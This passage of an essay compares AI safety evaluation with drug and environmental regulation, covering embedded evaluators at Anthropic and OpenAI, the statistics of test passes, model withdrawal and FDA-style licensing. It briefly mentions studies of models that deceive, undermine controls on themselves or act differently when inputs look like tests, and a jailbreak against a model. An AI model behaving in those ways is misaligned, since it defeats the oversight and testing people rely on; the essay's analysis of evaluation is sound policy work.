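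Chatbot companies are in the same position. ChatGPT would probably appear in more incident reports than a small rival even if it were much safer, because far more people use it. To compare the two, outsiders would need to know how many conversations each had about medicine or suicide, and with what sort of people. Outsiders can test both chatbots, a check they didn't have on Merck's memos, but they can't count the conversations.

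### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers began to let outsiders see some of their internal information. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

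OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The work is narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, so readers should at least learn what OpenAI did not let the team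 see.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

Access of this kind can reveal things that testing a finished model can't. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release, and that safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Outside researchers who can only send messages to a chatbot can't observe that internal use, monitoring or procedures.

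One episode already resembles the reporting of VIGOR. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. As with the 0.2 in VIGOR, the published wording was accurate but misleading. An outsider pointed this out within about three months, whereas the journal took five years to correct VIGOR. But most of the evidence was redacted, so the public still could not check it.

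A report can be redacted without hiding much that matters. METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the redacted material was not important to the report's conclusions. Every such report should include a statement like that, so readers know whether the missing parts matter.

Independence is a harder problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke the authority it has granted. Gyges wrote this a month before the access began. The right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism, but the rest still applies. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government examiners, either company could end its arrangement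 after an unwelcome report, though this would do some harm to its reputation. None of the evaluators can stop a release.

These arrangements deal with VIGOR's problem better than with leaded petrol's. An evaluator with full access to Merck's files in July 2000 could have reported the three missing heart attacks. But if nobody in Kehoe's laboratory had measured what lead did to children's intelligence, reading every file there would not have revealed it. The agreements with OpenAI mainly cover how models behave and how well the company tests and monitors them. They do not require anyone to find out whether users end up lonelier, less capable or worse informed. Kehoe's rule therefore applies to AI harms of that sort, because sales continue while the company best placed to look for the harm has little reason to.

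A regulator could change this by letting a developer release a chatbot immediately, on condition that the developer pays an outside body to follow a random sample of users and a comparison group. The body would choose which outcomes to measure in advance, use the same cut-off date for good and bad results, and publish all its findings. This would cost OpenAI or Anthropic very little but could ruin a company with a few thousand users, so the requirement should apply only once a product has enough users for a small effect on each to matter.

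## How far the precedents reach: selection of cases and real differences

Making a company pay to follow its users is worth the trouble only if a product can pass its tests before release and still be dangerous. Rofecoxib and CFCs both did, and cases like theirs suggest an argument about AI:

1. Some products passed their safety tests and then did serious harm, because the tests were too short, measured the wrong thing or had some other identifiable fault.
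2. Tests of AI systems have the same faults.
3. Nothing else about AI makes up for them.
4. So when an AI system passes its tests, that is weak evidence that it is safe.

The history is accurate, but it covers a few products that people remember because they caused harm. Many other drugs had equally short trials and did little harm, but hardly anyone writes about them. To know how often products that pass safety tests turn out to be safe, we need to count those drugs too.

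### How often approved drugs turn out to be dangerous

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) made such a count for all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Their abstract appears in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, a post for a medical college library. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one later safety event. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 59 FDA safety communications, and 61 new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label.

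About a third of the drugs had risks that the FDA thought worth a public warning, but only 1.4% were withdrawn because of them. With three withdrawals, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4%. Rofecoxib was also withdrawn for safety reasons, but the FDA approved it before the period this study covers. A boxed warning doesn't mean approval was a mistake, because a drug with a serious side effect may still be the best choice for some patients.

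The result depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 69% of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, but most of these actions were new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label. The share is at most 23% if we count only the kinds of event that Downing and colleagues used. An older estimate, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, gives a new drug a 20% chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years.

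A short trial is a poor reason to think a particular drug is dangerous. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If the 222 drugs were typical, most of them had trials with the same faults as rofecoxib's, yet nearly 99% of the 222 were never withdrawn for safety reasons.

But these figures include only harm that somebody noticed, so they don't show that trials catch nearly everything. Among drugs with a safety event, the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the later warnings showed the FDA taking its responsibilities seriously, but also that many patients take a drug before its risks are clear. Researchers needed more than fifty years to establish what leaded petrol did to children's intelligence, so a 12-year follow-up would have missed it.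 A list of known failures leaves out both the products that were safe and those whose harm nobody has found yet.

The old cases can show what a given test is unable to detect. A trial of 3,000 patients that finds no harm can't rule out a side effect that strikes one patient in 2,000, whether the drug is harmless or dangerous. How often there is harm to detect is a separate question, and for AI nobody knows the answer, because nobody has followed every chatbot released in some period and counted those that did serious harm.

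### When the alarm was false

Regulators also make the opposite mistake of acting against dangers that turn out not to exist. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes on early warnings, mostly about cases in which governments acted too late. For the first, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

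They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts, which gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each case with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or with national reviews and journal articles where there were none. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list divides like this:

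| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a swine flu vaccination programme, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in expectation of a crop disease.

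Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Cox (2007) had objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original study called highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating a claimed statistical association as proof of cause. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution* that the confidence ratings were the researchers' own judgement. It also objected to a definition that excludes every scare on which regulators did not act. However, it wrongly said that the review treats the safety of the MMR vaccine as unsettled.

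If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be regulations against risks that did not exist, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20 out of 88. Even if every case were settled, the review couldn't show how common false alarms are, because it examined a collection of complaints rather than a sample of regulations. It does give good reason to distrust many of the examples that critics of regulation use.

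Precautions can hurt people. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base in which one soldier died, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December, health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have delayed vaccination if the flu had returned, but it would have avoided most of the harm.

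People can also blame a scare for more than it caused. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm from the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as too small to measure, and notes that no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades afterwards. But according to Hansen and Tickner, utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975, largely because of cost.

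### How much a pass should change our minds

We can put numbers on what a test result is worth. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a product does some particular serious harm. Let d be the test's detection rate, meaning the chance that a harmful product fails it, and f its false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless product fails it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a product is harmful even though it passed is

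P(harmful | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%:

| Detection rate | Probability of harm after a pass | Probability of harm after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

If a test detects 50% of harmful products, a pass cuts the probability that a product is harmful by a little less than half, while a fail makes it five times as high. So a test that is too weak to show that a product is safe can still give good reason to stop it. If the test detects only 5% of harmful products, they fail no more often than harmless ones, and the result is no evidence either way.

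The detection rate depends on the harm as well as the test. The same set of benchmarks might catch 95% of models that readily explain how to make a nerve agent, but only 5% of models that leave students less able to write. A pass would then be strong evidence that a model doesn't cause the first harm, but almost no evidence that it doesn't cause the second.

Additional tests help if they miss different harmful products. Suppose a product passes two tests that each detect half of harmful products. If the tests' misses are independent, the probability that the product is harmful falls to about 3%, but if both tests miss the same products, it stays above 5%. Twenty benchmarks that all use the same automated grader may not provide much more evidence than one.

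Developers can measure the detection rate for harms they already know about by training a fault into, for example, 20 copies of a model and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests caught 18, the detection rate for that fault would probably be between 68% and 99%. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and developers can't plant faults they haven't thought of.

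Choosing p is harder. The share of drugs that companies withdrew, 1.4%, isn't a suitable value because those drugs had already passed their trials. That figure is closer to a probability of harm after a pass, and it applies to drugs.

### New versions every few months

AI tests share some faults with the older ones. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. But AI differs from a drug or a gas in ways that affect how well anyone can measure its harm.

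One difference is that AI models change more often than drugs. The rofecoxib that Merck withdrew in 2004 was the same substance it had tested in the 1990s, so the results of successive trials could accumulate. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI models, says they "often come and go in just 10-15 months". At that rate, if a model's harms took 4.2 years to come to light, as the first safety events did for the drugs Downing studied, its developer would have replaced it at least three times before the first warning.

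It can also be unclear what counts as the same model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that allow drug regulation to work, beginning with a clearly defined thing to regulate. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because the patients all took the same molecule. Other companies can retrain an AI model or build it into new software, and either change can alter its risks, so evidence about the original may no longer apply.

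This makes measurement harder, mainly for slow harms, since a test that takes an afternoon can be repeated for every release. Evidence about people's habits should also stay useful for longer than evidence about a model. If students stop practising their writing because a chatbot does it for them, a better chatbot is unlikely to get them practising again. A three-year study of those students would still be useful after three changes of model, although it might not show whether one version was worse than another.

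### Records and reruns

A company that runs a model on its own computers can record the model's answers and rerun any prompt. This makes harm that is visible in the text much easier to measure than the harm from drugs or petrol was.

Developers have to try each prompt more than once, because the same input can give different outputs. By the rule of three, if a prompt gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing is becoming expensive by the standards of computer science. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of processor time. That is still very little compared with a trial like VIGOR.

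Records of real use can also improve the tests. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a model that writes working code that people often misunderstand and misapply. A benchmark that only runs the code would not detect this. A developer who has seen this happen can add a test of whether the code is easy to read.

Storing conversations reduces privacy, which is why some customers disliked Anthropic's decision, mentioned in *Suspending Fable 5 access*, to keep customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days. The records also contain what people typed but usually not what happened to them afterwards. Rerunning a test won't help if the model behaves differently whenever its input looks like a test. And when people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no records.

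### Taking a product back

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* explains that the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 was back the next day. OpenAI had also replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas CFCs stay in the air for decades after factories stop making them.

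A model is just as hard to recall once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using, copying and changing the model, even if the developer later discovers a problem.

Even for a hosted model, quick withdrawal helps only after somebody has noticed the harm. Suppose a fault injures 100 people a month and takes 40 months to discover. If the developer then withdraws the model immediately, 4,000 people will have been injured, compared with 4,300 if the withdrawal takes three months. Merck, too, could have stopped selling rofecoxib at any time, but that did not protect the patients who were harmed before it did so.

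Being able to withdraw a model makes it safer to learn from its use, though it doesn't make tests before release more accurate. The developer of a hosted model can give a new version to a random 1% of users, compare them with the rest, and stop if they fare worse, which makes measurement easier. Releasing the weights makes measurement harder, because the developer can't choose who gets the model or count the people who use it.

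Easy withdrawal also makes it easier to act on a false alarm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders don't know what made Fable 5 too dangerous to offer, or what later made it safe enough. Without that information, they can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

### Harms that people disagree about

The AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, argues that drug regulators answer a comparatively simple question, which is whether a drug works when judged by an outcome agreed in advance. Preventing heart attacks is one such outcome, since almost everyone thinks a heart attack is bad and doctors can usually agree on who has had one. Makers of general-purpose AI rarely claim anything so specific. The people an AI system affects are also often not its users, as when an employer uses one to choose between job applicants.

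Many of a chatbot's effects depend on what its users decide to do. In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 married people use a chatbot for a year and 10,000 other married people do not. Three hundred of the users leave their partners, compared with 200 of the others. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. But whether the extra 100 separations are a harm depends on what those marriages were like, and two people who knew the couples well might still disagree. Changes in political opinion raise the same difficulty.

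Carpenter and Ezell also write that regulators know most of the ways a drug can injure people, such as liver damage, and have good methods for estimating the risk. But for some harms from AI, they write, nobody can give a credible probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined.

All this makes measurement harder, and a larger trial won't settle a disagreement about values. But nobody seriously disputes that a wrong drug dose or a false accusation of a crime is harmful. Drug regulators also have to make value judgements, since they could not work out from VIGOR how many stomach bleeds were as bad as one heart attack. Researchers can report contested outcomes separately and leave readers to weigh them. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a similar approach to "misinformation", measuring separately whether a model's statements are accurate, whether people believe them, and how the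 statements spread.

Developers can test a hosted model for harm that shows in its text on a scale that no drug company could match, which helps make up for the faults in AI tests. Little about AI makes up for those faults when the effects on people are slow or contested, and the rapid turnover of models makes such effects even harder to study.

### Should AI have its own FDA?

*Certified Safe* (2024) draws the most direct lesson from the history of drugs. In the 1930s, the FDA had to send nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover shipments of a dangerous medicine. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The paper compares AI developers with the drug companies of that time, which largely regulated themselves, and proposes a similar approval system.

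Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, attribute the enormous amount of drug testing to the regulator's power to refuse approval, because a company can't earn anything from a drug until the regulator approves it. If they are right, copying drug trial methods without that power would achieve much less.

Carpenter and Ezell think that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for the most advanced AI, because it is hard to define the product, list its risks or know about every test. They don't call it impossible, and they want governments to experiment. They also report that companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Evidently, a regulator's power to refuse approval is better at getting tests done before a drug goes on sale than afterwards.

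In July 2024 the AI Now Institute concluded that the FDA offered useful lessons for AI but not a detailed plan to follow. The institute particularly values the FDA's requirement that companies produce and document evidence that outsiders would otherwise never see. Such a requirement would be useful even if no regulator could block a release.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who had said the government might require advanced models to be "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The essay's main example is propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after patients in Europe could get it. It cites estimates that delays to this and similar drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, and argues that holding back an AI model could do even more harm. The Cato Institute agrees that FDA-style approval would be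 a bad way to govern AI, but considers it more predictable than the informal process that led to Fable 5's shutdown.

Delay is a serious objection to compulsory approval, but it doesn't affect how strongly a passed test supports a claim of safety. Passing a test that detects 20% of harmful models is weak evidence of safety, whether the test takes a day or ten years. But weak evidence of safety is not evidence of harm, so it can't by itself justify keeping a model off the market.

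What to do in between depends on how cautious one wants to be. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) describes a range of positions. Weak precaution means only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Under strong precaution, the seller has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it, which is roughly the reverse of Kehoe's rule. A hosted chatbot usually needs only weak precaution, because its developer can release it gradually, monitor how people use it and withdraw it. The case for demanding strong evidence in advance is better when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot take them back.
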